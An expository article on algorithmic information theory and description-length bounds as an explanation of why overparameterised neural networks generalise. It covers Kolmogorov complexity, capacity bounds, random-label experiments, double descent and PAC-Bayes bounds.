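# Algorithmic information theory as an explanation of why deep networks generalise

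## The puzzle of overparameterised networks and the concepts needed

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Its founders developed it in the 1960s to give a precise account of randomness and prediction. Physicists and computer scientists have since used it to study why large neural networks make good predictions about data they were not trained on, even though they have enough capacity to memorise their training data and learn nothing else.

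A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them little by little until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. This is usually done by some form of gradient descent, which moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. A network with more weights than training examples is overparameterised.

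Overparameterised networks ought to fail to generalise, by the old rule of thumb that a model with too many free parameters can fit almost anything. Freeman Dyson once showed Enrico Fermi a calculation that closely matched Fermi's measurements. Fermi dismissed it because it had four free parameters, quoting John von Neumann's remark that four are enough to fit an elephant. According to a University of Oxford article that retells the story, the close match did turn out to be an accident of the fitting. Statistical learning theory makes this worry precise through capacity, which is how rich a set of functions a model can express. Large networks have enough capacity to fit even random labels.

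### Counting the functions that fit

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied the puzzle in a case small enough to count every possible function. Their network took seven bits as input and returned a 0 or a 1. Seven bits make 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, and a function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. They trained the network on the right answers for 64 inputs and tested it on the other 64.

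A function that fits all 64 training examples can still give any answers on the 64 unseen inputs, which leaves 2^64 candidates, about 18 billion billion. Only about 83 million of them, or roughly one in 220 billion, get at least 58 of the 64 unseen answers right. The average candidate gets half of the unseen answers wrong, so a learner that picks at random does no better than chance. The network had ten layers of 40 units, which makes well over ten thousand weights for 64 examples, and it could express any of these functions. Yet after training to zero error, it predicted the unseen answers far better than chance when the target function was simple, though it did poorly when the target was very complex.

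The odds are worse for realistic tasks. With ten classes and 1,000 test images, the functions that fit the training set can label the test set in 10^1000 ways, only one of which is correct.

The count is of functions, not settings of the weights. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, and a layer of 40 units allows about 8 × 10^47 such reorderings. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, built their account on the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function it computes. Because enormous numbers of settings lead to the same function, the number of weights is a poor guide to how complicated the function is. For example, a network with ten thousand weights computes a constant function if all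 of them are zero.

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. For a network that fits its training set perfectly, the gap equals the error on new data. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit equally well. One way to quantify this preference is the prior over functions, P(f), which is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. It can be estimated without training data by drawing the weights many times (Mingard and colleagues did so 10^8 times) and recording how often each function appears. A network without any preference would give each of the 2^128 functions the same probability, 2^-128.

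Researchers generally agree that some inductive bias must be at work. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues this from the universal approximation theorems, which show that networks can approximate arbitrary functions. A class that rich will fit the training data, so the fit alone cannot explain good predictions. There is less agreement on whether this makes networks special. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that it does not, and reproduces benign overfitting (a perfect fit to noisy data that does little harm to predictions) in simple linear models. It proposes "soft" inductive biases, which exclude no function but prefer some to others. This is a fair objection to the idea that networks invalidate existing statistical theory, but it leaves open which functions networks prefer. Algorithmic information theory offers a definite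 answer, which is that they prefer functions with short descriptions.

### The shortest program

A fair coin tossed 10,000 times has the same probability, 2^-10000, of producing the alternating string 0101010101010101... as of producing any particular irregular string, such as one recorded from actual tosses that begins 0110100011101011. The two strings differ in the length of the shortest program that prints them. The program "Print 01, 5,000 times" produces the alternating string, and it needs only a fixed amount of program text plus the 13 bits that encode the number 5,000. For the recorded string, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that quotes the string in full.

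The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, which is one that can run any program. A string can look random and still have low complexity. The first 10,000 binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a short program generates them, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. The definition also covers functions. The outputs of a seven-input Boolean function, listed in a fixed order, form a 128-bit string, and the complexity of that string serves as the complexity of the function.

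The length of the shortest program for x depends on the programming language, but only up to an additive constant. A Lisp programmer can write a Java interpreter in Lisp and put it in front of the shortest Java program for x. The complexity of x in Lisp is therefore at most its complexity in Java plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction, so the complexities of x in any two universal languages differ by at most a constant C that depends on the languages and not on x, a result called the invariance theorem.

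An interpreter of some thousands of bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can far exceed the complexity of a 128-bit string. Grünwald and Vitányi accept that the theory is therefore about what happens as strings grow, and that saying one particular string has a complexity of so many bits is "not very meaningful". Experiments with seven-input networks therefore depend heavily on which complexity measure the experimenters choose.

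They have to choose one, because no program can compute K. If one could, we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity is at least a million bits. This second program would contain the procedure for computing K, a loop and the number one million. If the procedure and the loop took 50,000 bits, the whole program would be little more than 50,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. The same contradiction arises however long the procedure and the loop are, since we can replace the million with a large enough number.

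We can still find upper limits on K(x). The length of any program that prints x is one, and so is the length of a compressed file of x plus that of its decompressor. In general, nobody can tell how far such a limit is above the true value. Researchers therefore use a complexity proxy, a computable stand-in for K. Mingard and colleagues used one based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated stretches in a string. Such a proxy would rate the digits of π as random, even though a short program can print them.

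The explanation also relies heavily on the fact that few objects have low complexity K, which follows from counting alone. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 binary strings shorter than k bits, and each program outputs at most one object, so fewer than 2^k objects have complexity below k. This holds in every language, because the argument does not depend on what the programs mean. Among strings of 10,000 bits, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

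In the Boolean task, 2^64 functions fit the training data. Fewer than 2^40 functions of any kind have descriptions shorter than 40 bits, so at most one in 16 million of the fitting functions is that simple. A learner that regularly finds such simple functions cannot be doing so by picking at random from those that fit.

### From code lengths to probabilities

The count treats every description below a cut-off alike. Weighting each description by its length gives a finer measure, but it requires a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. For example, if four objects have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, a receiver can split 0101100 only into 0, 10, 110 and 0, so the message needs no marks between codewords.

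Now toss a fair coin and write down the results until they spell a codeword. The chance of spelling a given codeword of length l is 2^-l. Since no codeword begins another, a run of tosses can never stop at two different codewords, so these chances add up to at most 1:

Σ 2^-l ≤ 1, with the sum taken over all codewords.

This is the Kraft inequality. In the example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality belongs to some prefix code. We can therefore convert between code lengths and probabilities. An object with an l-bit codeword has probability 2^-l, and an object with probability p should get a codeword of about log2(1/p) bits.

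Programs can also form a prefix code if the computer can recognise where each program ends. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a scheme that puts a string's length before the string itself, which adds about 2 log2 n + 1 bits to a string of n bits, or some 28 bits to a string of 10,000. If K is defined using such programs, the values 2^-K(x) sum to at most 1 over all x, so they act as probabilities, with simpler objects getting higher ones. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes this assignment as "a rigorous form of Occam's razor". For a network, P(f) comes from drawing weights at random, while 2^-K(f) comes from program lengths, but both are distributions over functions, so we can check how closely they agree.

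### Earlier attempts to make networks simple

Algorithmic information theory has linked program length to prediction from the start. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, wanted a general method for continuing a long sequence of symbols. He assigned sequences prior probabilities based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print them. Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966 independently arrived at the same measure of complexity.

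Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld (1990), in *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, studied how random initial weights affect a network's complexity. A learning method without randomness produces a classifier no more complex than the training data plus the learning program, because those two are enough to rebuild it. Random initial weights add information that is in neither. Averaging a great many networks removes it, because the average depends only on the data, the program and a short instruction to repeat the training. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld trained 17 small networks on 200 points, some with flipped labels. On 1,000 new points, the individual networks made 223 mistakes on average and the best made 205, while the averaged model made 200. By the standard measure, the averaged model has more capacity than the individual networks and should have done worse. They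 concluded that guarantees based on capacity "may sometimes be unduly pessimistic".

The experiment is weaker evidence that complexity is the cause, because averaging also cancels independent errors, however complex the result. A network with no hidden units, the simplest tested, made 169 mistakes, fewer than any of the others. Curiously, random weights are a contaminant in this account but the source of the preference for simplicity in the modern one.

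*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) put description length into the training objective. Suppose a sender must transmit the correct outputs to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit a trained network's weights and its remaining errors. Under this objective, the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. The sender can save bits by sending less precise weights, and the method adds noise to each weight to find how much imprecision the predictions can tolerate.

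Hinton and van Camp tested the penalty on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, using a network with 521 weights and only 105 training cases. Without any penalty, the network had a relative error of 0.967, barely better than the 1 scored by always guessing the average. With the penalty, the error fell to 0.286. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, came close at 0.317. But a network that ignored its inputs and always output the average had the shortest message. They called this "a serious embarrassment", either for the principle or for their way of coding the weights. With so few cases, a code that needs many bits to describe useful weights will favour this constant output.

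Schmidhuber (1997), in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*, replaced gradient descent with a search through programs that write out a network's weights, giving priority to short and fast programs. Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, rebuilt two of his experiments. In one, a single linear unit with 100 inputs must learn from three training examples to count how many inputs are on. The correct solution sets all 100 weights to 1. Gradient descent has trouble finding it because the weight of an input that is off in all three examples receives no gradient. The search found a four-symbol program that produces the solution by writing a 1 in a loop. Two programs of that length fitted the three examples, and both were right on every other input. A hundred weights can thus have a very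 short description. Schmidhuber limited the claim to toy problems, and the method remained impractical for large applications.

### The explanation as four claims

In each of these projects the simplicity came from something the researchers added, whether an average, a penalty or a search. The proposal of Valle-Pérez and colleagues in 2018 was that ordinary networks need no such addition, because the parameter-function map already favours simple functions. As an explanation of why networks generalise, it takes four claims:

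1. A function that fits the training data and has a short description, in a language fixed beforehand, will probably do about as well on new data from the same source.
2. The regularities in real data have short descriptions.
3. A network with randomly drawn weights is much more likely to compute a function with a short description than one with a long description. The preference has to be steep, because the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity.
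4. Training preserves the preference, so that gradient descent arrives at simple functions among all those that fit.

The first claim is mathematical, so it needs a proof. Classical theory treats simplicity as a property of whole classes of models and proves that it helps generalisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys recent explanations of this type and finds that they treat simplicity as a property of individual models and offer no such proof. An account based on description length must supply one for the functions that networks actually learn, with bounds small enough to be informative.

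The second claim is about the world and the other two are about networks, so any one of them can fail while the others hold. In the Boolean experiment, for example, the network predicted poorly on very complex targets, even though it had the same available weights, prior and training method as on simple ones.

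## Capacity bounds and why they say little about large networks

Classical statistical learning theory assumes that the training examples and all future examples are drawn independently from one unknown source. If a function is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its training error is like the share of heads in a run of coin tosses, and with enough examples it is close to the function's error on new data. With 10,000 examples, the two differ by more than two percentage points for fewer than one in a thousand training sets.

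A learner, however, chooses its function after looking at the examples. Among a million candidates, some may fit well by luck, and the learner tends to pick those. The theory therefore needs a stronger property called uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability, the training error is close to the true error for every function in the class at once. The learner may then pick any function in the class, by any method, and that function's training error will still be a fair estimate of its true error.

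For a class of N functions and n examples, the worst case is that the chances of being misled by each function simply add up. This gives a bound on the gap that holds for all N functions together with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap ≤ √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

With a million functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about three percentage points. The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so it can be small even for large classes.

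### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Most classes of interest are infinite, but they can label any finite set of points in only finitely many ways. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. Its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters.

A threshold function on a line outputs 1 to the right of some value and 0 to the left. Such functions can give a single point either label, but given two points, they can never label the left one 1 and the right one 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Functions that output 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it can label two points in all four ways, but they cannot label three points 1, 0, 1, so their VC dimension is 2.

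In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this isn't true in general. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* points out, the sine curves sin(αx) have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension, because α can be chosen so that the curve passes above or below any number of suitably placed points in any pattern.

The central theorem of the field states that a class of yes-or-no functions has uniform convergence for every source of data, including the least favourable, exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The gap is then at most of the order of √(d log n / n). *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes from this generality that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning across all sources and still fail to explain why one algorithm does well on one source.

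*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) shows how large the VC dimension d can get for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. With W weights in L layers, the largest possible d grows in proportion to W × L × log W. A network with a million weights in ten layers can therefore easily have a VC dimension of 10^7.

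If we train such a network on 50,000 images, √(d/n) = √(10^7 / 50,000) = √200, or about 14, even without the logarithm. The bound then guarantees that the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most 1,400 percentage points, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. Bringing the term down to 0.1 would take a billion examples.

The bound is also uninformative for the seven-input Boolean network of Mingard and colleagues. The network can express every function on its 128 possible inputs, so its VC dimension is 128, and with 64 training examples √(d/n) is about 1.4. This value is the same for every target function, although the network predicted well on simple targets and badly on complex ones.

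Rademacher complexity measures capacity on the inputs actually at hand. Give each of the n training inputs a random sign, +1 or −1, by tossing a coin. Then find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average that agreement over many rounds of tossing:

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ],

where σᵢ is the sign given to input xᵢ. A single function with outputs of ±1 agrees with random signs only by chance, so its R is 0. A class made of one function and its negation can pick the luckier of the two, which gives about 0.08 for 100 inputs. A class that can match any signs has R = 1. The bound on the gap grows in proportion to R, and at R = 1 it is vacuous. Rademacher complexity is therefore the ability to fit random labels, which is something one can test on a real network.

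### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran that test in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained each of their standard image classifiers twice with the same algorithm settings, once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data with random labels. Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training.

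One of the networks, a small version of the Inception architecture with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy in both cases. Its accuracy on new images was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Networks also fitted images made entirely of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

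They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels to any n inputs of d numbers each. For 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, that is 103,072 weights, far fewer than the networks in the experiment had.

The experiment rules out any explanation based only on what the two runs share, such as the architecture, the number of weights or the training algorithm. A bound that depends only on these must be the same for both runs. It must be at least 90 points to cover the gap on random labels, so it is also at least 90 points on the true labels, where the actual gap was 14. Bounds based on VC dimension fail for this reason, as do those based on uniform stability, which measures how much the trained function can change when one example is replaced, whatever the labels are.

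The class of functions is still large if we count only those that gradient descent can reach, rather than all those the architecture can express. The same training procedure fitted the random labels, and a small class could not have fitted them.

Regularisation does not make the capacity argument work either. Regularisers discourage complicated solutions during training, for instance by penalising large weights. Cropping the images at random and penalising large weights raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on these regularisers. On ImageNet, a network trained with regularisers still fitted about 90% of the random labels.

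None of this contradicts the classical theorems. They show that a small class is enough for a guarantee, which is consistent with a large class doing well on a particular source. The experiment also does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the function that training finds.

The random-label experiment also doesn't count against an explanation by description length. Given the images, a function that fits all the labels is enough to recover them. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes hold about 166,000 bits, so a function that fits them almost certainly has no description much shorter than that. A function that fits the true labels may have a far shorter one. On this account, the same network finds a complex function when trained on random labels and a simpler one when trained on true labels, and the generalisation gap differs because the functions differ. Zhang and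 colleagues did not measure description lengths, so their experiment does not test this account.

### Uniform convergence over the functions that training finds

After 2016, many researchers tried to save uniform convergence by shrinking the class to the functions that gradient descent finds on real data. They typically described these functions by the size of their weights or by how far those weights had moved from their random starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that this strategy can fail however tightly the class is restricted to such functions.

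They first tested how such bounds change with more data. They trained a five-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. As the training set grew tenfold, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while two leading bounds rose by a factor of nearly 5. The weights moved further from their starting values when there was more data to fit, which raised the bounds by more than the larger sample lowered them. This problem was less severe when each update used more examples.

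They then built a case in which uniform convergence provably fails. Each input has two parts:

- **The signal** is a short vector that reveals the label y, which is +1 or −1. It equals 2y times a fixed vector u of length 1/√n.
- **The noise** consists of D random Gaussian numbers, with D much larger than n. They have nothing to do with the label, and their squares add up to about 32.

A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its signal weights become 2n times u, and its noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

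On a new input, the signal contributes 4y to the output. The noise contributes almost nothing, because two independent random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The classifier is therefore almost always right. On a training input, the signal again contributes 4y, but the noise contributes about 32y, because the classifier memorised that noise in its weights while learning the rule.

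Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set changes the output on each example to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. Uniform convergence requires every function in the class to have similar training and true errors on all but a small fraction δ of samples, and the excluded samples must be the same for every function. But each classifier has its own reversed sample, and there are too many of these to fit into the excluded fraction. The bound must therefore cover a classifier with a true error near 0 and a sample on which its error is 100%. This makes the bound close to 100%, even though every classifier in the class predicts well.

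Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training points.

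The result concerns only constructed tasks and training without explicit regularisation. It applies to two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the training error can exceed the true error, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that the usual one-sided PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem in this setting.

The example also raises a problem for accounts based on description length. The classifier's noise weights record the training set, so an exact description of the classifier is long. Setting those weights to zero gives a classifier that is just as good and has a very short description. A guarantee for this simplified classifier does not automatically apply to the original, and Nagarajan and Kolter prove that uniform convergence cannot extend it to the original in this example.

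### Double descent

Textbooks describe the effect of capacity with a U-shaped curve. As the class grows, test error falls because the class contains better functions, then rises because the learner begins to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the point at which the model can just fit every training example. Test error peaked at this threshold and then fell again, usually to below the lowest point of the U. They called this pattern double descent.

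Belkin and colleagues' clearest example is a network with fixed random weights in its first layer, so training adjusts only the last layer. With 10,000 MNIST digits as training data, test error peaked at 10,000 random features, where the classifier was useless. At that point essentially one setting of the weights fits the data, and it has to use features that barely relate to the digits. With more features, many settings fit, and they chose the one with the smallest weights. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, going from 40 features to 4,000 reduced the scaled size of the weights from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother.

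The peak can make extra data harmful. If the number of features stays fixed while the training set grows, an overparameterised model can move into the region where it barely fits the training data. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this in the linear case.

The strength of double descent as evidence against the classical picture depends on what one plots. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, re-examined the examples that did not involve deep networks. In the decision-tree example, Belkin and colleagues grew a single tree until it fitted the data, then averaged several trees. Each change on its own gives an ordinary curve, and Curth and colleagues could move the peak by starting to average earlier. In the linear example, the number of parameters the model effectively uses on new inputs stops rising after the threshold, and the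 error follows a U again when plotted against that number. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) adds that much of classical statistics measured error at the training inputs with freshly drawn outcomes, and that no second descent appears in that setting.

According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the peak generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers, possibly because methods such as stopping training early remove it.

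*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) traces the peak to the choice of a single function. Cheng and Spiegel trained image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomised. Individual networks showed the peak, but it disappeared when they averaged over many networks, sampled to approximate a Bayesian mixture of all the parameter settings that fit the data.

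They repeated the experiment with entirely random labels, where the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 1/10 and has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.303. Near the peak, individual networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they gave high probabilities to wrong classes, while the mixture's loss was 2.303. Both methods had the same class of functions available, so capacity alone cannot explain the difference.

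### Soft preferences and structural risk minimisation

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that none of these effects calls for a new theory. His example is a polynomial of degree 150, trained to minimise the error plus a penalty on each coefficient that doubles with every power of x. The coefficient of x^20 is thus penalised about a million times as heavily as the constant term. The polynomial follows data from a smooth curve using mostly its low powers, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly by using the high powers despite their penalty. Its capacity is enormous by the standard of the random-label experiment, yet the penalty explains its behaviour in both cases.

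Other models behave similarly. Gaussian processes put a probability distribution directly on functions, in this case one that favours smooth functions. When trained on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels, as in the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, they fit every label and do steadily worse on new images as more labels are altered. Double descent, which physicists had described by 1989, appears even in a linear model whose features are all noisy copies of the answer.

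Wilson concludes that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are the wrong tools, because they give looser bounds the more functions a learner could express. Older bounds use a weighted version of the sum over functions above, and loosen only when the chosen function is less probable under a preference fixed in advance. Wilson wrote the polynomial's preference into the penalty, but an ordinary network trained without regularisers has no such penalty, so its preference must come from somewhere else.

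The classical theory has its own form of soft preference, which Vapnik called structural risk minimisation. The learner has a sequence of function classes of increasing capacity, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. It picks the function with the smallest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with the capacity of the first class containing that function. It can pick a function from any class, but it prefers one from a richer class only if the reduction in training error is larger than the added penalty.

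Classifiers that choose between two labels by the sign of a degree-k polynomial in one variable have VC dimension k + 1. Suppose a learner picks the polynomial with the lowest score, defined as training error plus a penalty, which we simplify to √((k + 1)/n) for n examples. With 10,000 examples, a cubic that gets 5% of them wrong scores 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. A polynomial of degree 99 that gets none wrong scores 0 + 0.10 = 0.10, so the learner picks the cubic. With a million examples and the same error rates, the scores are 0.052 and 0.01, so the learner picks the polynomial of degree 99.

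In the first case the learner gave up a perfect fit for the sake of simplicity. Networks trained to zero error never do this, so *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* denies that structural risk minimisation explains their success. If a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, even the best classifier has an error of 10% on new data labelled in the same way. A network that fits every training label then has a gap of at least ten percentage points between training and test error, however many examples it sees, so no valid bound on the gap can shrink to zero. Wilson also treats structural risk minimisation as narrower than his proposal, since people mostly use it to choose a medium-sized model. However, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* notes that the bound Wilson relies on is essentially structural risk minimisation with classes weighted by Kolmogorov complexity.

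The theory doesn't specify the order of the classes. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap around after 18. Three observations show that a function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function x fits them and predicts 0 at 0. The function x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits them but predicts 9 at 0. The first belongs to the class of all functions ax + b, and the second to the class of all functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each class has 19² = 361 members, so the capacity bound would be the same whichever class was fixed in advance.

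## How a short description limits the generalisation gap

The capacity bound for a finite class gives every function in the class the same guarantee. A small change to its proof gives each function its own guarantee, which is stronger for functions with shorter descriptions.

### Deriving the bound

Start with one function h, chosen before anyone sees the n training examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test error exceeds the training error by more than a margin ε:

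P(test error > training error + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

With 50,000 examples and a margin of one percentage point, this chance is at most e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. We can also pick the acceptable chance of failure first and work out the margin. If h may fail with probability δ_h, the margin is

ε = √(ln(1/δ_h) / 2n).

A learner chooses among many functions, so we need margins that hold for all of them at once. Suppose we accept a total failure probability of δ, say 0.05. The capacity bound divides δ equally among the functions. We can instead give each function h a codeword from a prefix code, L(h) bits long, and let its margin fail with probability δ · 2^(−L(h)). A function with a 3-bit codeword then gets an eighth of δ, and one with a 20-bit codeword gets about a millionth.

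Added up, the failure probabilities come to δ times the sum of all the 2^(−L(h)). By the Kraft inequality that sum is at most 1, so the total stays within δ, even with infinitely many functions. Putting δ · 2^(−L(h)) into the formula for the margin gives the description-length bound, also known as the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function h satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

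The bound holds for all functions at once, so the learner may pick h after seeing the data and by any method. The number of weights does not appear in the bound.

Functions that fit the training data perfectly get a better bound. A function with a test error above ε gets n independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ · 2^(−L(h)) gives

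test error ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Without the square root, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as much data makes it ten times smaller rather than about three times smaller.

### Blumer and colleagues' Occam algorithms

Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth applied this argument to functions that fit the data perfectly in their 1987 paper *Occam's Razor*. They worked in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, in which a learner must, with high probability, find a low-error function in a reasonable time. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) explain in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that the obvious strategy of returning the shortest function that fits the data is often impractical. For some classes of functions, the search is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

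Blumer and colleagues showed that the learner does not need to find the shortest function that fits the data. If the target function has a description of ℓ bits and there are n training examples, an Occam algorithm may return any fitting function of at most ℓ^c · n^α bits, where c is at least 1 and α is at least 0 but less than 1. The permitted length can therefore grow with the number of examples, but less than proportionally.

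If the target is 100 bits long, c = 1 and α = 1/2, a learner given a million examples may return a function of 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 bits, a thousand times as long as the target. The bound on its error is still only about 7%. This makes it easier to explain why neural networks generalise, because gradient descent would only have to find a fairly simple function that fits the data, not the simplest one.

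### The bound in numbers

The table gives both bounds for 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05.

| Description length | Largest gap | Largest test error if the fit is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 65,000 bits | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 166,000 bits | 1.07 | 2.30 |
| 320 million bits | 47 | 4,436 |

A function described in 10,000 bits has a test error of at most about 14% if it fits the training data perfectly. For a network of ten million weights, written out at 32 bits each, the bound on the gap is 4,700 percentage points, which is as vacuous as the capacity bounds. A useful guarantee for such a network requires a much shorter description of the function it computes.

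Guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%. For a function that fits the training data perfectly, the bound improves on this only if the function's description is shorter than about 65,000 bits, or 1.3 bits per training example. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels almost certainly get a vacuous bound, because those labels contain about 166,000 bits. A network trained on the true labels can get a much better bound if its function has a short description.

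### Capacity bounds as the case of equal code lengths

In a class of N functions, we can give every function a codeword of log2 N bits, ignoring rounding. Then L(h) ln 2 equals ln N, and the description-length bound becomes

test error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This is the capacity bound for finite classes. It has ln(1/δ) where the earlier version had ln(2/δ), because it covers only the case where the training error is too far below the true error. Both theories use Hoeffding's inequality and add up the probabilities of failure. They differ in the prior, which is uniform over the class in capacity theory and favours some functions in the description-length theory.

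An unequal prior can greatly lower the limit on the generalisation gap for a favoured function while raising it only slightly for the others. With a million functions and 10,000 examples, codewords of equal length take about 20 bits each and limit the gap to 2.90 percentage points. If one favoured function instead has a 1-bit codeword and the others have about 21 bits each, the limit falls to 1.36 points for the favoured function and rises to 2.96 for each of the others.

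Sterkenburg (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: Regularization*, makes this argument for structural risk minimisation. His example has 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Compared with treating the largest class as a single whole, splitting it up roughly halves the error term for the 25th class and makes the term for the 100th only slightly worse. He uses a general theorem that covers both theories, in which the margin is proportional to

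√((d + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where d is the VC dimension of a class and w is the weight it received in advance. With a single class of weight 1, this is the ordinary capacity bound. If every class contains just one function, only the weights make a difference, as in the description-length bound.

### PAC-Bayes and flat regions

A weight that can take any real value has no finite description. Rounding it to 32 bits makes the description finite, but some of those bits may encode precision that the network does not need. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid counting the unneeded bits by applying to a distribution over models instead of a single model.

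Choose a prior P over models before seeing the data. After training, choose any distribution Q, and draw a fresh model from Q for each prediction. In one common form, the bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

The averages are over models drawn from Q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) over the same models, and it measures how much Q differs from the prior P. If Q always returns the same function h, and P gives that function probability 2^(−L(h)), the divergence is L(h) ln 2. The result is then the description-length bound with an added logarithmic term, equivalent to about nine extra bits at n = 50,000.

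The gain comes from flat regions of weight space, where changing the weights has little effect on the training error. Suppose the prior spreads a weight evenly over some range, and the network works equally well with any value in a particular eighth of that range. If Q is uniform over that eighth, its divergence from the prior is ln 8 nats, or 3 bits, however finely we measure the weight.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the divergence as a code length, using the bits-back argument. A sender who transmits the weight at 32-bit precision can choose any of the 2^29 values in the good eighth. That choice can carry 29 bits of another message, which a receiver who knows Q can recover. The net code length of the weight is therefore 32 − 29 = 3 bits.

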